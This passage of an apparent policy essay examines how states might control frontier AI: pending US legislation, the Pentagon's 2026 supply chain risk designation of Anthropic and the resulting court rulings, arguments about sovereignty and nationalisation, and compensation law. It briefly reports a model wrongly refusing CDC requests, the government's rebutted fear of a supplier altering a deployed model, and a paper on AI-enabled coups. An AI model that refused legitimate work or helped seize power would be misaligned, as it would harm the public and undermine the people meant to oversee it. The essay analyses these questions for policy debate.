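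The objection about expertise is harder to dismiss. Officials and Anthropic disagreed in June about whether the reported weakness was serious, and the public still has too little information to say who was right. A regulator that cannot judge such a claim will either order stops without good reason or accept whatever the company says. Mitch and colleagues consider expertise essential to a scheme, but few people have it, and companies can pay them far more than governments can. Licensed verifiers and embedded evaluators would bring in outside knowledge, although many will have worked for the companies they examine.

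Inspection also makes the weights somewhat less secure. Every evaluator with an employee's access is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. The FRONTIER Act would let companies require auditors to work on site and forbid them from taking notes or removing documents. An inspector can usually judge the defences around a weight file without being able to copy it, so a careful scheme could keep this risk small.

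### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wanted the Kill Switch Act to pass before then, but it was still in committee in late November. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

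A Democratic majority does not guarantee a law, because Trump prefers what he calls self-policing, and without his signature a bill needs two-thirds of both houses. Lawmakers had also not agreed on the main provisions, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, was more optimistic than a year earlier because voters were paying attention and states were passing their own laws. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

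State laws may be the hardest issue to settle. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. These are the main subjects of laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies would then have one set of rules, but if the federal law were weak, states could not impose stronger ones. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. Amodei and Lieu also want a federal minimum that states may exceed. The industry might accept regulation in return for uniform rules, and a federal minimum would provide less uniformity, so it could be harder to pass with Republican votes.

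## Whether a state can leave decisive power in private hands

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to limit what the American military could do with one of its AI models. The Pentagon's response led several commentators to argue that no state, whatever its laws, can allow private control of a technology as powerful as AI may become.

### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon's terms allowed work as sensitive as offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

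In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI would let a government learn about its citizens. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither use, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the military should pursue them.

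On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

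Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo justifying the designation and was also negotiating the contract. The morning after the signing, he wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft.

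Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed model does not change, and the company cannot reach it or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Anthropic's power over the military therefore consisted of a contract and the ability to train the next version differently, which is much less than the word "veto" suggests. Michael's better evidence was his account of a meeting in December 2025, at which he said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either limit. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack.

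### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. Lin ruled for the company in a preliminary decision on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused similar relief in April, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

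| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
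| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the D.C. Circuit majority that a company "manipulates" a model in the statute's sense when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter deployed models. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

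The majority's worry has some basis, because a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the majority's definition is broad enough that it could apply to any developer who can push a software update, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

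Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had become public by 4 December.

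Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work, but other agencies may use it. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits in the court record.

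### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic and Alignment*, argued days after the ultimatum expired that Anthropic had misunderstood its position. Thompson writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Legal rights ultimately rest on force.
2. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do.
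3. The AI companies, and Amodei most of all, say that AI is becoming such a capability.
4. A state will not let a private company set the terms on which it may use a capability of that kind.

Thompson concludes that Anthropic must leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or else the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He mostly describes how states behave rather than endorsing it, though he also writes that an independent private power "simply isn't tolerable". The journalist Nilay Patel called the essay a "full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber (2026), on his blog Daring Fireball, read it as a case against rule by corporations.

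Thompson's claim about force is most plausible between states. His own example is international law, and Hobbes observed that sovereigns have no common power above them. But Anthropic and the Pentagon do have one. A judge with no troops ruled against Secretary of War Hegseth. The government's lawyers argued their case before her and conceded that he had no statutory authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Thompson could answer that officials had little reason to defy a judge over a contract worth at most $200 million when other companies were willing to supply them. They might defy one if they thought the country's survival depended on a single model.

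As Thompson points out, the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. But North Korea also has an army and a territory that American police cannot enter, whereas they can enter the buildings where an American company keeps its chips. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models. Weights would restrict the holder's own government as nuclear weapons do only if the model helped the holder resist arrest, for example by disabling police and army computers. Thompson wrote in March that AI models were obviously not yet powerful enough to rival the military. They have since become much better at cyberattacks, but no company is known to have used a model to attack its own government.

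Thompson supports the claim that AI is becoming so powerful with Amodei's comparison to nuclear weapons. This is a fair argument against Amodei, who has little reason to object if officials believe him, but it is weaker evidence about AI because such forecasts also attract investors. Anthropic also defended its limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was too unreliable for them, which is hard to reconcile with Claude being a decisive weapon.

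Even if AI does become that powerful, a state has more choices than Thompson allows. It can buy from a competitor, train its own model, license companies or pass a law about particular uses. Neither of his two options has come about since March. Anthropic did not give way, and the government neither destroyed it nor removed Amodei. By April, news reports said the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos model. When the company went public in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion, about five times as much as in February. Thompson could reply that the state's choices narrow only when one company has something the state cannot get elsewhere. His argument would then be a forecast about a situation that has not yet arisen, and the short leads AI companies have held over each other in recent years are a reason to doubt that it will arise soon.

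### Smith's monopoly on force

The economist and blogger Noah Smith agrees with Thompson but puts more weight on domestic order. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because a state that a private militia could defeat could no longer make laws or protect anyone. Since many people in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, he equates a company's demand for full control of it with a demand for a private nuclear arsenal. Smith imagines a world ruled by a few company heads, each with an "enslaved god", and thinks any state, democratic or not, will try to prevent that by seizing some control of frontier AI. He dislikes Hegseth's methods but advises the companies to submit.

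The sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state is narrower than Smith's. For Weber, a state successfully claims a monopoly on the *legitimate* use of force, which means others may use force only as far as the state permits. Private guards and gun owners are compatible with this. Federal law even allows civilians to register working tank guns, so Smith's example of something no citizen may own, a tank with a working gun, is less clear than he suggests. A private holder of dangerous weights could likewise operate under a licence without ending the state's monopoly, unless the holder became able to ignore the licence.

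Smith also conflates using a weapon with declining to supply one. A company that could attack the police with its model would threaten the state's monopoly on force, but a company that refuses to help the military watch Americans uses no force, just like a gunsmith who won't sell to the army. Refusal becomes a form of control only when the military depends on the supplier and cannot replace it in time. That danger is real for a system already in use, but the military can reduce it by keeping a second supplier and running copies of the model that the company cannot alter.

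In the second half of his essay, Smith describes a different danger, that an angry teenager could persuade an AI agent to design a virus and order it from a laboratory. This is a reason to control who uses powerful models and for what. It counts more heavily against open-weight models, whose users no one can screen, and is not a reason to take the weights away from a company that screens its customers.

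### How far AI resembles the bomb

No private company has ever held the atomic bomb independently, so the government never had to take it from one. The American government developed the bomb in the Manhattan Project, and Congress made the fissile material for it public property in 1946, before there was a private nuclear industry. Frontier models come from companies that raised their own money, though they also benefited from publicly funded research. This difference matters for what the government would owe a company whose model it took over, but it does little to refute Thompson, who asks what would have happened if a private company *had* invented the bomb.

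The physical differences matter more. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can measure it. Model weights are easy to copy and have none of these properties. The closest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, which governments can count and whose sale they can restrict. If the analogy supports any policy, it is public control over large concentrations of chips more than over weights.

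Specific statutes also govern nuclear technology. Federal law forbids private persons to possess atomic weapons, but since 1964 it has let companies own reactor fuel under licence. No comparable statute covers weights, so an official who treats a model like a bomb today must find authority in other laws, as the Pentagon tried to do with procurement law. This gap does not prove that AI must stay in private hands, because Congress could pass such a statute.

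Most people who use a frontier model want help with programs, documents or research. Smith concedes this and gives the example of cars, which can kill a crowd but which people may own because the economy depends on them. A general-purpose tool can still be decisive in war, as railways and computers have been. States have usually left such tools with private owners while controlling military versions and particular uses. For AI, a state might closely control a model's ability to design pathogens or attack networks and leave ordinary commerce alone. But one set of weights may contain all these abilities, so a thief who copies a commercial model gets its dangerous abilities too.

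### What a state may do about it

Even if Thompson and Smith are right about what states will do, that does not show that states would be right to do it. States have also jailed critics and confiscated newspapers when they felt threatened. The prediction is still useful, because a company that knows its government will not tolerate full independence can negotiate limits while it has something to offer. A legislature can likewise set up a fair procedure before officials improvise one, though it would have to decide what is fair on other grounds.

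Dean Ball, who also criticised the release of Kimi K3, gave the best-known defence of Anthropic in a post that Smith quotes at length. Ball concedes that the military probably should not accept policy limits from a supplier, and that companies probably should not propose them. But two administrations had agreed to the terms. If the Pentagon had changed its mind, it could have cancelled the contract and explained why. Instead, it threatened the company's existence, which signalled to every investor that companies must accept the government's terms or be destroyed. Ball thinks that private property means nothing if the government can do this whenever it invokes national security.

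Ball's distinction between refusing to buy from a company and punishing it is sound, and Lin made much the same distinction. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but not that it may forbid its contractors to do business with a company it dislikes. One of Smith's readers added that a Democratic administration could use the same power against SpaceX or Palantir, which gives Republicans a practical reason to agree.

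Cancelling a contract is an adequate answer only while the government can find a good enough model elsewhere. If one company had a much better model than anyone else, cancellation would leave the military without it while the company kept it. Ball's argument would then rule out arbitrary punishment of the company, but not a statute that applied to every holder of such a model. Property owners have never been exempt from general laws, and on Kant's view the company has title to distant copies only because of public law.

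Both courts tested Hegseth's actions against a statute and the Constitution, and neither treated military necessity as enough by itself. They disagreed about how much Congress had allowed. A state bound by law should handle Thompson's conflict this way, which means the outcome may depend more on how courts read the vague word "manipulate" in a procurement law than on any theory of sovereignty. It would be better for Congress to decide openly how much power the military should have over its AI suppliers.

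### Who speaks for the public

Thompson's more persuasive point is about legitimacy. Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public, yet Anthropic wanted him to restrict what an elected president's military could do. This argument can be made without mentioning force. The people bound by public decisions, such as those about war and the surveillance of citizens, should be able to authorise and remove whoever makes them. They cannot do this with a company's executives, so executives should not make such decisions. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military relies on.

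Amodei answered that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and had only declined to supply its product for two purposes. Whether that amounts to making public policy depends on how many alternatives the government has. A caterer who refuses to cook for the army has no influence on strategy, but if every capable AI developer refused the same task, their contracts would restrict the government as a law would, without a legislature having passed one.

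The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks neither party in the dispute speaks for the public. Trump's election does not authorise him to do whatever his lawyers consider lawful, let alone punish a critic, as Lin found he had done. Anthropic's managers answer to shareholders and to their own principles. Gruber similarly complained that Congress was absent from the dispute. The Pentagon insisted that existing law set sufficient limits, and Anthropic replied that the law was out of date. A legislature is the usual place to settle such a disagreement, and Congress could have settled this one for every supplier at once.

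The argument from legitimacy applies more strongly to decisions that attracted less anger. When Anthropic chose in April which organisations could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, it in effect decided who would become safer from attack first. No official had assigned it that task. The choice may have been sensible, and waiting for a public body to decide might have left everyone exposed for longer. But organisations left off the list had nowhere to appeal, whereas the Pentagon was able to move its business to OpenAI.

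### Private holders as a check on the state

Some people see the lack of public authority over the companies as an advantage. A government that wants to spy on its critics or attack its own citizens has always needed many clerks, police officers and soldiers, and some of them may refuse. If AI does their work, a supplier may be the last party outside the government able to refuse. On this view, the military should have to persuade people who do not take its orders, and the veto that Hegseth complained Anthropic wanted would be a benefit. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

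The dispute also shows how weak this check is when companies compete. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within days. Suppose a government wants help with something abusive and can ask five suppliers, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is only about 33%. A single company that alone held the best model could resist the government more effectively, but it would also be the private power that Smith fears most, with the fewest checks on its own conduct.

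Companies also can't be relied on to protect other people's freedom. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during the negotiations, and any company can drop its remaining restrictions when a new owner or a large enough contract makes that attractive. A company may even prefer to help the government watch its critics. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, fewer suppliers are likely to refuse.

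Anthropic held out partly because it could sue. The lawsuit forced the government to produce its four-page justification, and a judge compared it with what officials had said and done at the time. A company with only its exclusive possession of the weights to rely on would have had to submit, move its staff and chips abroad, or refuse and find out whether Thompson was right. Private holders can therefore restrain a government that still obeys its courts, but they offer much less protection against one that has stopped. A statute banning the two disputed uses would have the same weakness, but it would bind the military as well as its suppliers.

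## State ownership of the weights

Advocates of state ownership argue that governments unwilling to keep depending on a company's terms should try to get the weights for themselves, alone or with other states. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizing a company as the far end of a continuum of state control, because a government can decide who holds, releases and uses a model long before it owns anything.

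### Degrees of state control

A state can buy a copy of the weights, direct a company that keeps them, own a share of that company, seize the weights, or take over the whole company.

| Degree | Who can copy the weights | Who decides how people use them | Who can withhold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a copy | The company, and the state as far as the contract allows | Each party for its own copy | The company can refuse to supply later versions |
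| Direction of a private holder | The company | The company, except where the state gives orders | The state can stop sales, and the company cannot refuse an order |
| A share in ownership | The company | Its managers, subject to any votes or veto the shares carry | Its managers, with the same limits |
| Seizure of the weights | The state, and the company if it may keep a copy | The state | The state, but the company's staff can refuse to build a successor |
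| Takeover of the company | The state | The state | The state |

Shares may give a government very little control. The United States bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025 without taking a seat on its board. Kalash (2026) writes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and he thinks AI companies may welcome a small public stake because it would make them look more legitimate. Non-voting shares would leave the managers in control of the weights and give the government a financial reason to regulate the company gently. By contrast, Kim describes proposals in *Why we need a TVA for AI* for "golden shares" that would let governments veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake. A government could use such a share to stop a release without putting officials in charge of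 the company.

If the state seizes only a model's weights, rivals may match the model in about five months. To stay at the frontier, the state would also need the company's chips, methods and staff. Taking over the company would give it the chips and records, but employees could still resign.

### The case for a public holder

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected the American government to start some kind of project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could keep the weights from Chinese spies, and that a system of such military importance belonged under a public chain of command. He imagined something closer to a defence partnership with the companies than a forced takeover. The forecast date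 has not yet arrived. In the more than two years since the essays appeared, the government has supervised AI companies and punished one of them, but it has not taken any over.

In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig of the Singaporean bank DBS and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. DBS's podcast about their article, *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, is about the more flexible question of whether the public sector should own AI or at least a substantial part of its equity. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their reasons. They argue that advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, and that states already control nuclear technology because it has both peaceful and destructive uses. They also argue that a handful of companies could turn their economic power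 into political power, and that the public deserves part of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data.

Only some of these reasons concern who holds the weights. A tax or non-voting shares could give the public its part of the profits while the companies kept exclusive access to their models. The safety argument does concern who holds the weights, but it supports state ownership only if a state would guard and use them better than a regulated company would.

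In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take AI companies without paying for them. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and considers its control a question of sovereignty. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model over a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for emergency orders does not make smaller harms lawful.

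Ackerman's evidence supports halting development at least as well as it supports state ownership. He is right that people who think their product might kill everyone have given the public a reason not to leave the decision to them. But if building such a system is itself dangerous, the danger remains when a government seizes the laboratory and continues the work.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes waiting until the companies fail, then nationalizing them and dividing each in two. Congress would oversee the research as it oversees the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computing like a water or power utility. Schneier and Sanders thought in August that the companies could collapse because their models are expensive, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. In November,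 investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion.

Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to become open and transparent. A state that published its models' weights would give up exclusive possession, so public ownership can serve both people who want everyone to have the weights and people who want only the government to have them. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. None of these laboratories is known to hold a frontier model.

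### The case against

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, regards a model like Mythos as both a weapon and business software. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the country gains from such models only if firms throughout the economy can use them, and that a Pentagon project would slow their adoption. The project would also lose staff, because foreign nationals make up as much as half of the researchers at frontier laboratories and might not be able to work on it.

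The Manhattan Project shows that a secret programme can employ foreigners. Enrico Fermi worked on the bomb before he became an American citizen, and a team of British scientists joined the work at Los Alamos. One of them, the German-born Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. A government could accept that risk again, but it would lose some of the security it took over the weights to gain. Pay is easier to arrange, since private contractors run several of the US government's nuclear laboratories and can set salaries outside the civil service scale. Schneier and Sanders would instead keep pay in line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave.

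Cost is another difficulty. Ball doubts that Americans would spend hundreds of billions of tax dollars on public data centres when many already dislike privately funded ones. Buying Anthropic alone at its November price would cost about ten times the $200 billion that, according to Schneier and Sanders, Congress devotes to research and development each year.

Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership of AI companies and small government stakes in them. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a government stake would require officials to choose which firms, techniques and uses deserve support, and that markets discover this better through competition. He also fears for free speech. A government that owned a product that answers people's questions could make it favour the government's answers. Thierer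 would address concerns about AI with broad taxes and general regulations instead.

Khanna accepts that there is some case for nationalising the most capable models, but not chip factories or the thousands of firms that build applications. Even for those models, he would prefer the state to act as a referee. He argues that AI know-how has already spread across universities, open models and borders, so no state can contain it. He also expects bureaucracies to produce safer but slower and less capable AI. Some advocates of public ownership would consider slower progress an advantage, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked for it. Slowness is a strong objection only if the benefits of AI are urgent or a less careful foreign developer would take the lead.

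### Control that grows by steps

Many observers expect the American government to get what it wants without owning anything, a process they call "soft nationalisation". The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence. Officials first ask for information, such as test results and the location of large computing clusters. They then attach conditions to training runs, releases and customers. Later, companies develop classified models at secure sites, and the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power. A takeover would follow only if all this failed or there was a crisis.

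The article names several events that could speed up the move toward state control: a model with an alarming new ability, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a company, or a Chinese breakthrough. It describes one step so far, the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order, which gives the government 30 days' access to a model before release. Some executives reportedly believe that the government now expects them to take part. Cloud companies have also gained influence, because Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials about the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the export order.

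According to Leicht, companies cooperate with the government even though no law requires it, because they fear what officials might do if they refused and because many are worried about their own products. They also need the government's goodwill for their data centres, while the government needs them to keep its strategic lead and support the stock market. Leicht thinks government control could become permanent, because a government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and hold back other developers.

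China's government has less need to seize model weights because it can already influence AI companies through licences, procurement, computing power and party channels, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make a laboratory useful. China's example suggests that a strong state may prefer private ownership even when no court would stop it from taking the weights.

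Gradual control fits the events of 2026 better than a sudden takeover does, but the steps can be reversed. The government withdrew its export order after 18 days, and a court struck down one of the two designations against Anthropic. Control through requests alone disadvantages both the companies and the public, because Congress never votes on the transfer of power and the company has no clear point at which it can sue for compensation.

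### Compulsory powers in American law

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon also threatened to use against Anthropic. The Act lets the president require firms to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests.

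It is doubtful that the Act covers the weights themselves. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject an order for something it does not supply. A company that sells only access to its models could argue that it does not supply copies of its weights. OpenAI would find this harder to argue, because it has given weights to Microsoft. But the department can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject. No court appears to have decided whether the department could do this for a model.

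The Act once contained a separate power to requisition property in return for payment, but Congress ended it in 1953, so confiscation under today's Act would rely on a power it no longer contains. A provision from the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it requires fair payment. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, a description that fits artillery shells better than a general-purpose model.

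Secrecy laws give the state even less power over weights, and none of them gives it a copy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. Companies protect weights as trade secrets and do not apply for patents on them, so such an order would have nothing to cover. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces the data, but this restriction would apply more easily to particular answers from a model than to the whole file of weights.

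Congress could pass a new statute. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, according to the Cairo Review. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill under which the government would take half of each leading AI company and pay the public a yearly dividend. The article values Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion combined, so half would be worth about $3.85 trillion. Most of Alphabet's and Meta's value comes from businesses such as advertising, so a stake in the whole company corresponds poorly to control of its models.

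Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. A government takeover is unlikely to get that much support. A small government stake might not be vetoed, since senior officials in the Trump administration have discussed the government acquiring shares in AI companies.

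### The steel mills of 1952

A president who did not want to wait for Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman feared that a strike would stop the production of steel for weapons, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

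Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and he found no source for this seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Two statutes did allow some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. One of them was the Defense Production Act, which included a power to requisition property.

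Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised his action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when he acted against its will. A president who seized weights today could not rely on the power that Congress ended in 1953. If the FRONTIER Act became law, his power would probably be at its weakest, because the Act would make its own procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe.

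*Youngstown* protects a company better against an open seizure than against quick copying of its weights. The Court ruled quickly, 55 days after the government seized the steel mills, but that is more than a third of a five-month lead. Commerce Secretary Sawyer could return the mills, whereas a court that found the copying of weights unlawful could only order officials to delete their copies. The company would have no reliable way to check whether copies remained on classified computers.

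### What the state would owe for a copy

The state can take property if a statute authorizes it, but the Constitution's takings clause requires "just compensation". If officials lawfully copied a company's best model and left the company its own copy, the company could still run the model, sell access and train successors, so it might appear to have lost nothing.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) supports the opposite conclusion. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the takings clause, and that the right to exclude others is central to this property. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data, because the value of a trade secret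 lies in the advantage over competitors who do not have it.

Monsanto had a possible claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978. During that period, a statute guaranteed the secrecy of data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Data submitted before 1972 had no such guarantee. After 1978, the law specified in advance how the agency could use companies' data, and companies that submitted data anyway accepted those terms in return for permission to sell their products.

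The amount owed for weights therefore depends on what officials do with the copy and what the government promised. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the company's lead earns it an extra $1 billion a month and will last four more months.

- If agencies use the copy in place of access for which they would have paid $50 million a month, the company loses $200 million in sales.
- If the government's site has a 3% yearly risk of theft, the chance of a theft within four months is about 1%. The added risk costs the company at most about $40 million on average.
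- If officials pass the copy to a competitor that starts selling access at once, the company could lose the whole $4 billion.

Courts measure compensation by the owner's loss, not the taker's gain, so the state would not owe more if the model turned out to be worth $20 billion to the military. The company might ask for the price of a copy, but nobody sells frontier weights on an open market, so a judge would have to estimate that price.

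Purely internal use is the hardest case to predict. *Monsanto* concerned disclosing trade secrets to competitors and using them for competitors' benefit, and an agency that keeps its copy secret does neither. But the company has still lost its right to exclude the agency, much as a patent owner does when the government uses an invention without a licence. A statute requires the government to pay patent owners for such use, but no similar statute covers trade secrets, so the company would have to rely on the Constitution for compensation.

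Congress could reduce what it would have to pay by requiring every company that wants to sell a frontier model to deposit a copy with an agency. Under *Monsanto*, a company that went ahead on those terms might have no claim. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to let the government demand part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished harmless raisins from the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. A model that can break into computer networks is closer to the pesticides, but the government would still have to explain why safety requires a copy and not just an inspection. It would be harder for the government to avoid paying for models that officials had already received under a promise of confidentiality. The June executive order makes such a promise, although it may count for less than the statutory guarantee in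 *Monsanto*.

A takeover would cost far more. During the Second World War, the army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court later required the government to pay for the firm's lost customers as well as the use of its building. An AI company would similarly seek payment for its customers and its prospects. Courts usually ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking, so officials could not lower the price of Anthropic by threatening it first. Ackerman's proposal to pay nothing would therefore fail under the Constitution as courts read it today. Schneier and Sanders avoid the problem by proposing that the government wait for a collapse, when the market price would be low for other reasons.

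### Coups with the help of AI

Compensation protects shareholders, but the greater risk to everyone else is what a government might do with the weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, a seizure of power. It warns that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who can stop a coup by refusing to take part.

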